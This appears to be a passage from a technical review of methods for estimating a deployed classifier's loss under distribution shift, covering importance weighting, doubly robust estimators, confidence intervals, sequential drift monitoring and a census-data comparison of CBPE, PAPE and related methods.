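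In the CelebA experiment, models classified photographs of celebrities' faces as male or female. The researchers divided the photographs so that those already labelled as blurry made up about 1% of the source and 30% of the target. ResNet-50, the larger of the two types of model they tested, classified 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones correctly. Mandoline received the blur label as its only slice, so its estimate was the average of these two accuracies, weighted by the proportions of sharp and blurry images in the target. This gives 0.7 × 97.5% + 0.3 × 91%, or about 95.6%, which matches the true target accuracy. The result shows how much it helps to know exactly what has changed, but an evaluator seldom knows this.

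On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the classifier weights gave the best estimate. The slices recorded whether a comment mentioned each of eight identities, and the researchers created the shift by grouping the test comments by which identities they mentioned and discarding a random share of each group. Overlap was probably good, and the source had about 45,000 comments, so a classifier with many features worked well. Replacing the human labels with keyword searches did not make the estimate worse, and its error was 0.10. These searches were much better than the one in the running example, and Mandoline did not use its noise correction in any of the three tests in the table.

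In the SNLI to MNLI test, the models predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI's sentences come from a single genre and MNLI's from several. The slices used only the evaluated model's own output: three for the predicted class and six for ranges of entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Mandoline's largest error was 5.9 points, compared with 17.9 for the classifier weights. Simply reweighting by the frequency of each combination of slices had the same largest error, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the choice of features rather than from how Mandoline estimates weights.

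The hardest test used HANS, a collection in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. SNLI contains such pairs too, but the second sentence fails to follow in only 1.7% of them, compared with half of those in HANS. The researchers moved 1% of HANS, about 300 labelled examples, into the source. As they added slices, the average error fell:

| Slices | Average error, percentage points |
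|---|---|
| Reused words | 16.9 |
| + signs that the second sentence does not follow | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + entropy of the model's output | 5.9 |
| + domain classifier's output | 0.6 |

The last step depends on the labelled HANS examples. The domain classifier, a fine-tuned language model, separated them perfectly from the SNLI examples, so the estimate nearly reduced to the model's accuracy on 300 labelled target examples. The fine-tuned classifier's weights alone gave an error of 1.2. An accuracy measured on 300 random examples has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so the difference between 1.2 and 0.6 is weak evidence about which method is better. The earlier rows are more relevant to an evaluator who has no target labels.

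### The model's own outputs

The deployed model's predictions and confidence can help to check the weights. They are also convenient features for the domain classifier because there are few of them. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of slices, without tuning, for three models trained on film reviews. Average errors on four other collections ranged from 0.2 to 4.7 points. One of the four was a collection of tweets, on which accuracy fell by as much as 23 points.

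Weighting on outputs assumes that, for any given output, the model is right equally often in the source and the target. This assumption fails if the model is as confident on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones but less accurate. In the running example, a model with the same outputs on A and B would get an estimated R_q of 0.09.

The SNLI to MNLI results suggest a milder version of this problem, with imperfect features correcting only part of the shift, as in the keyword search. One model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 73.9%. Mandoline estimated 79.9%, which was much closer than the 91.8% from the classifier weights, which wrongly predicted that accuracy would rise. For seven of the eight models, Mandoline underestimated the size of the change from the source accuracy.

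Ideally, the classifier's only input would be the conditional loss μ(x). Inputs with the same μ(x) have the same expected loss by definition, so other differences between them can't bias the estimate. Clivio and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed features and fairly simple models, the analogous score for treatment effects has the best overlap in a family of scores that avoid bias. But the evaluator has to estimate μ from source data, and a poor estimate of μ can make the loss estimate less accurate.

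In their simulations with 500 observations, 1,000 features and poor overlap, weighting on all features gave a root mean square error of 3.59. Weighting on the predicted outcome alone reduced the error to 0.96 when the outcome model suited the data, but increased it to 4.46 when the model did not. A score halfway between the predicted outcome and the predicted treatment gave errors of 0.96 and 3.27 in the same two cases, so it was safer. Most of the error was bias, so lower variance explains little of the improvement.

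### Learned embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually taken from inside a neural network, that represents an input. It has fewer dimensions than an image or a recording and keeps more information than the model's final output. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) learns an embedding from labelled source data, trains a domain classifier on it, and uses the resulting weights to train a new predictor. On six data sets, this gave the highest average accuracy among four variants, including one that used the same embedding but computed the weights from the original inputs.

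They also prove that if the embedding keeps everything relevant to the label, the error bound for the weights depends on the embedding's dimension instead of the input's. At moderate smoothness (β = 2 in their notation), halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with 5 dimensions and 2⁵² times with 100. If the embedding loses relevant information, the label's distribution given the embedding can differ between source and target even when covariate shift holds for the original inputs. The bound then has an extra term that more data can't remove.

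A fixed model's loss depends on its prediction as well as the label, so an embedding that preserves information about the label is not quite enough to evaluate it. The evaluator can add the prediction as another feature. A natural choice is an embedding from the evaluated model's last hidden layer, which already determines the prediction. But a model sometimes errs because it has failed to learn a distinction, which may also be missing from its embedding. If the model represents two kinds of input identically and is right on only one of them, weights based on its embedding can't reflect a shift from one to the other. An embedding from a different model may be safer. The same concern applies to text embeddings for language models.

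In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tested weights based on the evaluated model's own embeddings. The model classified ten-second recordings into 15 kinds of place. They selected small labelled sets from 1,620 recordings in several ways, then tried to estimate the model's accuracy on the full collection. When they chose recordings to be as different from each other as possible, the unweighted accuracy was too low, and weights from a logistic regression on the 100-dimensional embeddings brought it close to the true value with 300 labels or fewer. When they chose one typical recording from each of many clusters, the same method overestimated the accuracy, and methods based on local density did better.

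None of the weighting methods corrected the estimate when the labelled set consisted of the recordings on which the model was least confident. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information in the labelled set. It can also be seen as a lack of overlap in the model's confidence, a feature closely related to the loss. The labelled set contained hardly any recordings on which the model was confident, so no choice of weights could make it represent such recordings.

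## How can the estimate be protected against errors, and how uncertain is it?

A weighted estimate depends entirely on its weights, which may be wrong. The evaluator can add some protection by fitting another model to predict the deployed model's loss. If the weights and the predicted losses are combined properly, the estimate is correct when either of them is right.

### Predicting the loss

Under covariate shift, the conditional loss μ(x) is the same in the source and the target, so R_q = E_q[μ(X)]. The evaluator can fit a model μ̂ to the losses recorded on the held-out source examples, then average its predictions over the target inputs x_j:

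(1/n_q) Σ μ̂(x_j).

Morrison and colleagues call this the conditional loss estimator, and it needs no domain classifier. In the running example, with 200 target inputs in A and 300 in B, it gives (200 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.25)/500 = 0.17.

Any regression method can supply μ̂. Sometimes there is a shortcut. If the label is yes or no and the loss is the squared error of a predicted probability f(x), known as the Brier score, then

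μ(x) = η(x)(1 − f(x))² + (1 − η(x)) f(x)²,

where η(x) is the true probability of "yes" at x. The evaluator then has to estimate only η, using the source labels. It is tempting to save the work and use f(x) for η(x), which turns the formula into f(x)(1 − f(x)). But this assumes that the deployed model's probabilities are right, which is part of what the evaluation is meant to find out.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, argue that predicting a model's errors can be easier than predicting the labels, because it may be enough to recognise the groups on which the model performs poorly. Their error predictors were still weak, explaining less than 30% of the variance in the errors on four tabular data sets.

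The conditional loss estimator also extrapolates without warning. Suppose the target is again 30% A, 50% B and 20% C, but C never occurs in the source. A regression will still predict a loss for C. If it predicts the same loss for C as for B, the estimate is 0.19, although the data are compatible with any risk from 0.14 to 0.34.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts with the predicted losses and uses the weights to correct them:

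(1/n_q) Σ μ̂(x_j) + (1/n_p) Σ w_i [ℓ_i − μ̂(x_i)].

The first sum runs over target inputs and the second over source examples. Setting μ̂ to zero everywhere gives the plain weighted estimate, and setting the weights to zero gives the conditional loss estimate.

If μ̂ is right, the differences ℓ_i − μ̂(x_i) average zero at every input, so the correction also averages zero, whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the correction averages E_q[μ(X) − μ̂(X)], the amount needed to remove the first sum's bias.

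The table shows what happens in the two-group example, where the true risk is 0.17:

| Weights on A and B | Predicted loss on A and B | Weighting alone | Predicted loss alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (wrong) | 0.05 and 0.25 (right) | 0.090 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 and 3 (right) | 0.09 and 0.09 (wrong) | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.170 |
| 1 and 1 (wrong) | 0.09 and 0.09 (wrong) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
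| 0.86 and 2.08 (wrong) | 0.06 and 0.20 (wrong) | 0.138 | 0.144 | 0.158 |
| 0.11 and 18 (wrong) | 0.06 and 0.20 (wrong) | 0.904 | 0.144 | 0.323 |

In the second row, the correction is 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.09) + 0.2 × 3 × (0.25 − 0.09) = 0.08, which raises the estimate from 0.09 to 0.17. In the fourth row, both models are somewhat wrong, and combining them is more accurate than using either one alone.

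The last row uses the overconfident classifier from earlier. The combination is much worse there than the predicted losses alone, because the enormous weights multiply even a small error in μ̂. Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights instead of n_p helps a lot, reducing the estimate from 0.323 to 0.193, and the estimator remains doubly robust. The checks on the weights are still necessary.

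### Why the errors multiply

Shi and colleagues state an exact identity for estimators of this kind. For fixed estimates ŵ and μ̂, the average error of the doubly robust estimate is

E_p[(w − ŵ)(μ̂ − μ)].

At each input, the error in the weight multiplies the error in the predicted loss. The resulting error in the estimate is therefore at most the product of their root mean square errors. In the third row of the table, the root mean square error is 1 for the weights and 0.08 for the predicted losses, so the limit is 0.08, and the estimate is off by that full amount. It would be off by less if the two errors were less closely related.

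This product matters most for confidence intervals. The standard error of an average shrinks like n^(−1/2) as the sample size n grows. A flexible classifier's errors usually shrink more slowly, perhaps like n^(−1/3), and so does the bias of a plain weighted estimate. Suppose that bias equals one standard error with 1,000 examples. With a million, the standard error is about 32 times smaller but the bias is only 10 times smaller, so the bias is more than three standard errors. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true risk about 11% of the time, down from about 83% with 1,000 examples. This is why Morrison and colleagues say that the standard intervals are invalid for plain weighting with a machine-learned classifier.

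If the errors in ŵ and μ̂ both shrink like n^(−1/3), their product shrinks like n^(−2/3). If the doubly robust estimate starts with the same bias of one standard error, its interval would contain the true risk about 94% of the time with a million examples.

Ulichney and Coston's sufficient condition is that every auxiliary model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The product of two such errors then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), so the bias eventually becomes negligible next to the standard error. This requirement is fairly mild, because at a rate of n^(−1/4), halving a model's error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual n^(−1/2). Their theorem also requires cross-fitting or a separate sample for the auxiliary models.

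These results describe what happens as samples grow without limit. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) proves bounds for finite samples, but for training a model rather than evaluating a fixed one. The leading bias term in its bound is again the product of two errors, one in the density ratio and one in a preliminary regression. If these errors shrink like n^(−α) and n^(−β), the doubly robust method does better than plain weighting whenever α + β exceeds ½, according to the paper's comparison of the bounds.

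The bound is too loose to serve as an error bar. With the running example's sample sizes, a largest weight of 3, and 95% confidence, one of its terms is already about 10, while the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 4. The bound also grows with the largest estimated weight. Double robustness reduces the bias from wrong weights, but large weights still make the estimate noisy.

### An interval for the degradation

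To estimate the degradation, the evaluator subtracts the average source loss from the doubly robust estimate of R_q:

(1/n_q) Σ μ̂(x_j) + (1/n_p) Σ {w_i [ℓ_i − μ̂(x_i)] − ℓ_i}.

The source and target samples are independent, so the variance is approximately

Var_q[μ̂(X)]/n_q + Var_p[w(ℓ − μ̂) − ℓ]/n_p.

The evaluator can estimate both variances from the spread of the terms in each sum. The standard error is the square root of the two variances added together, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval. Ulichney and Coston justify this kind of interval for the target risk with an influence function, which describes how much each example moves the estimate. Shi and colleagues also add the variances from their separate samples.

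In the running example, the variance is 0.0096/500 + 0.166/1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.0136 and an interval from 0.053 to 0.107. About 90% of the variance comes from the source sample. Even unlimited target inputs would reduce the standard error only to 0.0129, so more labelled source examples from B would help far more.

R_q and R_p are estimated from the same source examples, so the two estimates are not independent. A sample that happens to contain too many errors raises both, and part of the effect cancels in their difference. Computing separate standard errors and combining them as if the estimates were independent would give a standard error of 0.021 for the difference, which is more than 50% too large.

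The variance formula omits the classifier's sampling error. When both auxiliary models are approaching the truth, that error affects the estimate only through the product of the two models' errors and soon becomes negligible. If μ̂ stays wrong however much data it gets, the estimate can still converge to the right value, but the classifier's sampling error then matters and the formula can give a confidence interval of the wrong width.

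A bootstrap interval can include the classifier's sampling error if the evaluator refits the classifier in every round. Each round draws new source and target samples, with replacement, from the existing ones, refits both the classifier and the loss model, and re-estimates R_q and R_p. The spread of their difference over, say, 1,000 rounds gives the interval. With cross-fitting, all copies of a record have to go into the same fold, as related records do.

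The bootstrap does not make plain weighting reliable when the classifier improves slowly with more data. Ulichney and Coston warn that bootstrap intervals may be inaccurate for estimators without the doubly robust correction. Resampling also can't reveal a bias present in every round, such as one caused by conditional shift or by target inputs missing from the source data.

### Simulations and a lung cancer model

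Morrison and colleagues tested the three estimators in 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 observations and ten features. The deployed model was a logistic regression, and they estimated its Brier score in the target. Both the label and the chance of belonging to the source depended on three of the features and their squares. To make an auxiliary model wrong, they left out the squares:

| Estimator | Auxiliary models | Average error |
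|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted source average | None | −12% |
| Weighting | Correct | 0.07% |
| Weighting | Wrong | −2.9% |
| Conditional loss | Correct | 0.08% |
| Conditional loss | Wrong | −9.4% |
| Doubly robust | Only the classifier wrong | 0.05% |
| Doubly robust | Only the loss model wrong | −0.15% |
| Doubly robust | Both wrong | −6.4% |
| Doubly robust | Both flexible | −1.1% |

When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was more than twice as biased as the estimate from weighting with the same wrong classifier. The simulation was a hard test because the label and the source membership followed the same formula, so leaving out the squared terms made both models wrong about the same inputs. This could easily happen in practice if the evaluator leaves the same important feature out of both models.

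The flexible models were generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve to each feature and add the curves together. Their bias of 1.1% was about a sixth of the estimate's standard deviation, so it would hardly affect an interval. But the true formulas were also sums of separate curves, which suits these models, so formulas with interactions between features would have been a harder test.

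They then evaluated a model that predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. It was built on data from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of screening for current and former smokers. The trial's CT arm provided 25,825 people, half for training the model and half for testing it. The target population was all American adults who met the trial's entry criteria, represented by 189 people from a national health survey. The survey group differed considerably from the trial's participants. After adjustment for the survey's design, 36% had not finished high school, compared with 6% in the trial, and 62% still smoked, compared with 48%.

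The survey did not follow people long enough to record lung cancer, so the target had no labels. These are the estimated Brier scores, with bootstrap standard errors:

| Estimator | Brier score in the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Conditional loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were well above the unadjusted source average, which suggests that the model would do worse in the general population than in the trial. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they all assume covariate shift and would all be wrong if that assumption failed. The conditional loss estimator's small standard error isn't a reason to prefer it, because it avoids the noise from large weights by relying on a simple logistic regression, and the bootstrap doesn't measure how wrong that regression might be.

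In a separate test, Morrison and colleagues divided the trial's own participants into an artificial source and target, so they knew the target outcomes. The model in this test predicted whether a first CT scan would be positive. The true Brier score was 0.179. The unadjusted estimate was 0.019 too high, while the three adjusted estimates were off by less than 0.002 on average. The way the participants were divided guaranteed that covariate shift held, and a simple classifier could represent the weights.

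### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The intervals described so far are valid for a single check. If an evaluator checks a deployed model every month, using new data each time, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% over a year and 71% over two. Adding new data to the old makes the checks less independent, but repeated checks still raise the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard bound designed to fail 10% of the time. The false alarm rate was 10% when they checked once, but soon exceeded that when they kept checking.

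A simple remedy is to divide the permitted false alarm rate among the looks. If the number of looks is unlimited, the shares have to shrink. Halving the share at each look works badly because the required number of standard errors then grows about as fast as the standard error falls, so the interval stops narrowing. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that shares proportional to 1/i² for the i-th look did better, but were still less efficient than a bound designed for continuous monitoring.

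Such a bound is called time-uniform, meaning that it has a high probability of being right at all times at once. It can be built from a betting game. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that a model's error rate is 9%. Each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.91 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.91. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.09 × 1.91 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many bets are made. If the true error rate is 17%, as in the running example's target, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 100 labelled target inputs.

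If this game is run against every possible error rate, the lowest rate against which the gambler has not yet won is a lower bound on the true rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm when a time-uniform lower bound on the target risk exceeds an upper bound on the source risk plus a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The method doesn't require covariate shift, but it does require a bounded loss and true labels for at least some target inputs. These labels can arrive late.

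This protection makes the alarm less sensitive. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 source examples, the upper bound was about 0.025 above the estimated source risk. They also set a tolerance of 0.05, so the target risk had to exceed the estimated source risk by more than 0.075 before an alarm was likely. When the target keeps changing, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which understates a late increase. If the error rate is 9% for the first 1,000 inputs and 17% for the next 1,000, the running average is only 13%.

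The method ignored harmless changes. For a network trained on clean handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image was the only tested distortion that consistently raised an alarm. Blurred digits looked worse to a person but hardly reduced the network's accuracy.

### Monitoring with and without target labels

Weights from a domain classifier can also be used in a sequential test. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares each new example's prediction error with the errors on earlier labelled examples, weighted to resemble the new inputs. If covariate shift holds and the weights are right, the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the weighted ranking. The test keeps a running measure of the evidence against this, called a weighted conformal test martingale, and raises an alarm when it grows large enough.

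The ranking uses the new example's label, so this monitor needs target labels. A companion monitor uses only inputs. When the companion detects a change, the main monitor starts adapting its weights. If both monitors then raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too severe for reweighting. If only the main monitor does, they diagnose conditional shift. These diagnoses are useful hints, but they are less clear when both kinds of shift occur together. A poor domain classifier can also trigger the main alarm, because the false alarm guarantee assumes correct weights.

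On three data sets with conditional shift, the main monitor raised its alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 examples. A version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537, 603 and 803, with the same 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm. Under a weaker guarantee, which only limits how often false alarms occur, the main monitor's advantage was much smaller, and it had none on one data set. The main monitor detects a change in the ranking, which shows that the errors have changed, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm shows that the chosen loss has risen by more than the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theorem by adding a missing assumption, which holds automatically in the covariate shift setting they tested.

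*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* replaces the missing target losses with predicted ones. Using the predictions directly in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test worked poorly, so Amoukou and colleagues count how many target inputs have a predicted error above a threshold. They choose the threshold on labelled source data so that few of the inputs above it actually have low errors. Across several thousand artificial shifts, counting detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the predictions directly detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, counting detected 48% of the harmful shifts with 2% false alarms, while using the predictions directly detected 1%.

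The false alarm guarantee from Amoukou and colleagues assumes that wrongly flagged inputs do not become more common in the target, which is a strange assumption under covariate shift. If the method's threshold flags all of B in the running example, 75% of the flagged predictions are correct. Wrongly flagged inputs then rise from 15% of the source to 45% of the target, and the method's lower bound on the target error rate approaches 45% when the true rate is 17%. Amoukou and colleagues would have rejected this threshold, since they allowed at most 20% of flags to be wrong, and they found only small violations of the assumption in realistic data. But the example shows that the guarantee depends on an error predictor that can isolate the model's mistakes, and such a predictor may not exist.

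A few true labels make such assumptions less necessary. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 paper of that title, combines many synthetic labels with a small number of true ones from the target. This resembles the doubly robust estimator, except that the correction comes from the target itself and so needs no weights. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to detect when a risk exceeds a limit under shifts of any kind, and leaves monitoring without labels to future work. The main options differ as follows:

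| Monitor | Target labels | What an alarm indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes, possibly late | Average loss has risen by more than the tolerance |
| Prinster and colleagues, main monitor | Yes | Conditional shift or wrong weights |
| Prinster and colleagues, companion monitor | No | The inputs have changed |
| *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* | A few | Average loss has exceeded a limit |
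| Amoukou and colleagues | No | More inputs have a high predicted error |

Unlabelled inputs can also help decide when to pay for labels. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes a method that uses evidence of drift to set the size of random audits. According to the paper, the method can switch off a model whose risk is acceptable if the upper bound on that risk is too loose.

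None of these guarantees directly covers an evaluator who recomputes the weighted or doubly robust estimate each month. Every new estimate reuses the same labelled source sample, so an unlucky sample affects all of them. If the number of checks is fixed, dividing the total error rate among them is still reasonable. With 12 monthly checks and a total false alarm rate of 5%, each check is allowed a false alarm rate of 0.42%, and the estimated degradation must exceed 2.64 standard errors, instead of 1.64, to raise an alarm. In the running example, this raises the alarm threshold from 0.022 to 0.036, still well below the true rise of 0.08.

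## How close do the estimates come to the true loss in tests?

Researchers can test an estimator by hiding the target labels from it and then using them to compute the true loss. In a large study of this kind, published in 2025 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Białek and colleagues compared importance weighting with several methods that use the deployed model's confidence in its predictions. They also introduced PAPE, a method that combines that confidence with weights from a domain classifier.

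### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Its average confidence on the target is the simplest estimate of its accuracy there, and needs no labels. This works only if predictions made with, say, 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on the target. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, note that models tend to be overconfident when the data differ from their training data, so average confidence tends to overstate accuracy.

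Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) recalibrates the model's confidence on labelled source data, then averages it over the target. If the recalibrated confidence in the running example is 95% on A and 75% on B, the target average is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.83, which gives the correct risk of 0.17. But if the model is 91% confident in every prediction, in both groups, recalibration changes nothing, because the model is right 91% of the time on the source. CBPE then estimates a target risk of 0.09 instead of 0.17. CBPE therefore assumes, as weighting on the model's outputs does, that predictions made with the same confidence are right equally often in both distributions.

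Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions below it equals the source error rate. It then estimates the target error rate as the share of target predictions below that threshold. This makes ATC less sensitive to the exact confidence values, but it can fail even when confidence is perfectly calibrated in both distributions. Suppose the least confident 9% of source predictions all belong to B and make up 45% of B. Since B is 60% of the target, ATC estimates a target error rate of 0.45 × 0.6 = 27%, while the true rate is 17%.

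Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that accuracy changes in proportion to average confidence. Białek and colleagues estimated the ratio between the two changes by regression on many resampled versions of the source data.

Confidence optimal transport (COT) matches the model's outputs on the target with labels from the source so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, then uses the average mismatch as the estimated error rate. Suppose half of the source labels are positive, but the model confidently predicts "positive" for 80% of the target. COT has to match 30% of the outputs with the opposite label, so it estimates an error rate of 30%. This is a useful warning if half of the target is still positive, but if 80% is now positive, the model may be making no errors.

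Reverse testing trains a new model on the target inputs, using the deployed model's predictions as labels, and measures how well the new model does on the labelled source data. The idea is that if the deployed model does badly on the target, its predictions will be bad training labels.

### How PAPE works

PAPE stands for probabilistic adaptive performance estimation. For a classifier with two possible labels, it takes four steps:

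1. Train a domain classifier and convert its outputs to weights for the source examples, as in ordinary weighting.
2. Use the weighted source examples to fit a model that predicts the true label from the deployed model's score.
3. Apply this recalibration to the scores of the target inputs, which gives the probability that each prediction is right.
4. Average these probabilities to estimate accuracy.

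In the example where the model is always 91% confident, the weighted share of correct source predictions is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.75 = 0.83. PAPE therefore gives every target prediction an 83% chance of being right, so the estimated risk is 0.17.

Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated accuracy is at most the average calibration error that remains on the target. The weights still matter because wrong weights lead to the wrong recalibration.

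The same probabilities can estimate the F1 score, which equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For example, if the model predicts three inputs to be positive, and their recalibrated probabilities of being truly positive are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, those inputs contribute 2.4 expected true positives and 0.6 expected false positives.

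PAPE is closely related to the doubly robust estimator but leaves out the weighted correction to the predicted losses. If the recalibration matches the weighted source averages exactly, this correction is zero. PAPE's estimate can then be accurate even with wrong weights, as long as predictions with the same score are right equally often in both distributions.

PAPE should also have a lower variance than plain weighting. Weighting counts each source prediction as right or wrong, so one mistake on an input with a large weight can change the estimate a lot. PAPE averages probabilities, which vary less. Białek and colleagues prove that without a shift, the terms PAPE averages never have a higher variance than those weighting averages. In the running example's source, with calibrated confidences of 95% on A and 75% on B, the variance is 0.0064 for PAPE's terms and 0.082 for weighting's.

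However, this proof assumes the recalibration is known, and learning it from weighted source labels reintroduces much of the noise. When the model is always 91% confident, PAPE's estimate is exactly the self-normalised weighted estimate, with the same standard error. PAPE gains more when the model's confidence separates easy inputs from hard ones, because it takes the mix of confident and unconfident predictions directly from the target, while plain weighting has to reproduce it with weighted source examples.

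### The census comparison

Białek and colleagues used US census data from all 50 states to predict income, public health coverage, residential mobility, employment and travel time. For each state and task, they trained five types of model on data from 2015: a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. They used records from 2016 as the labelled source sample. They divided the records from 2017 and 2018 into chunks of 2,000 and treated each chunk as a separate target.

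They dropped cases with fewer than 6,000 source records and models that ranked people worse than chance. This left 959 dataset-model pairs and 36,557 chunks.

A model's measured accuracy on 2,000 records varies by chance even when the data distribution hasn't shifted. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly drew 2,000 records from the source and calculated the standard deviation of the model's performance across draws. They then divided each estimator's average absolute error by this standard deviation. A normally distributed error has an average absolute value of about 0.8 standard deviations, so an estimator that always returned the true risk would still score about 0.8.

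These are the scaled errors for three performance measures:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted source score | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| COT | 2.10 | – | – |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Importance weighting removed most of the avoidable error in the accuracy estimates, and PAPE removed slightly more. CBPE came close without a domain classifier, so in this data, predictions with the same confidence must have been right about equally often before and after most shifts. But CBPE made more large errors than the other two methods. Its root mean square error for accuracy, on the same scale, was 1.75, compared with 1.40 for weighting, 1.28 for PAPE and 2.88 for the unadjusted score.

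A rough calculation converts these figures to percentage points. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard deviation due to chance is about 0.9 points. If the error due to chance is unrelated to the rest of the error, subtracting its variance leaves typical errors of about 2.4 points for the unadjusted score, 1.3 for CBPE, 0.9 for weighting and 0.7 for PAPE.

The poor F1 results for ATC and DoC are less informative than they look, because both methods were designed to estimate accuracy and Białek and colleagues had to improvise versions for F1. For ATC, for example, they set the threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equalled the F1 score. There is no obvious reason why the share of target predictions above that threshold should follow F1.

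The benefit of adjusting also depended on how much performance had changed. When the change was within two standard deviations of chance, the unadjusted score was accurate enough. PAPE's lead over the other methods grew with the size of the change.

Most of these shifts were mild. Accuracy changed by an average of 1.62 standard deviations, or about 1.4 points for a model with 80% accuracy, and part of that change was due to chance. When a model is used in another state or hospital, its accuracy may change much more, as in the 9-point fall between West Virginia and Maryland. The test also covered only tabular data and binary classification. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, which sells monitoring software, but the NeurIPS paper describes its data and methods in enough detail for others to check the results.

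The comparison may also understate how well weighting can work. According to the paper's description, the domain classifier was a boosted-tree model with default settings, and it computed weights for the same source records it had trained on. Cross-fitting might have improved both weighting and PAPE. The comparison also left out the standard doubly robust estimator and Mandoline, which requires the user to specify what might have changed.

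### Other tables and smaller samples

Białek and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight data sets from TableShift, a collection of tabular data with deliberate shifts between domains. These shifts may violate the covariate shift assumption. For accuracy, the scaled error was 2.11 for the unadjusted score, 1.79 for CBPE, 1.59 for weighting and 1.52 for PAPE. The ranking was similar to that in the census test, but even PAPE's error was nearly twice the level expected by chance.

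This was still an easier test than many real deployments, because the labelled source sample included examples from the shifted domains. That makes good overlap more likely and gives the estimators some direct evidence about the labels in those domains. The scaling also seems to have worked less well. PAPE's error for F1 was 0.67, below the supposed minimum of 0.8, which suggests the researchers overestimated the chance variation in some data sets.

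They tested chunk sizes from 100 to 5,000 records on one case, a boosted-tree model predicting employment in California. Every method estimated AUROC less accurately with smaller chunks, and importance weighting lost the most accuracy. A domain classifier has little to learn from when the target sample has 100 inputs, and the AUROC measured on so few records is also noisy. The chunk size of 2,000 in the main comparison was therefore fairly favourable to importance weighting.

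### When weighting did worse than no adjustment

Inputs can also change because of a fault in the system that records them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulates changes in the inputs to a model that predicts whether subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, less active users become more common. In another, a failed join between two database tables sets the recorded activity of half the users to zero, although their behaviour has not changed.

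They compared weighting with a method that uses optimal transport to pair new records with labelled old ones and carry over the labels. This differs from COT, which uses the model's outputs. The average errors in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, were:

| What changed | No adjustment | Weighting | Pairing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
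| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The weighted estimate was nearly perfect when users' behaviour changed, but after the failed join it was worse than the unadjusted estimate. In the old data, users with zero recorded activity really were inactive and often left. Weighting gave these users more weight, even though many of the new zeros belonged to active subscribers. The covariate shift assumption held for users' actual activity but failed for the recorded activity that the model and domain classifier received.

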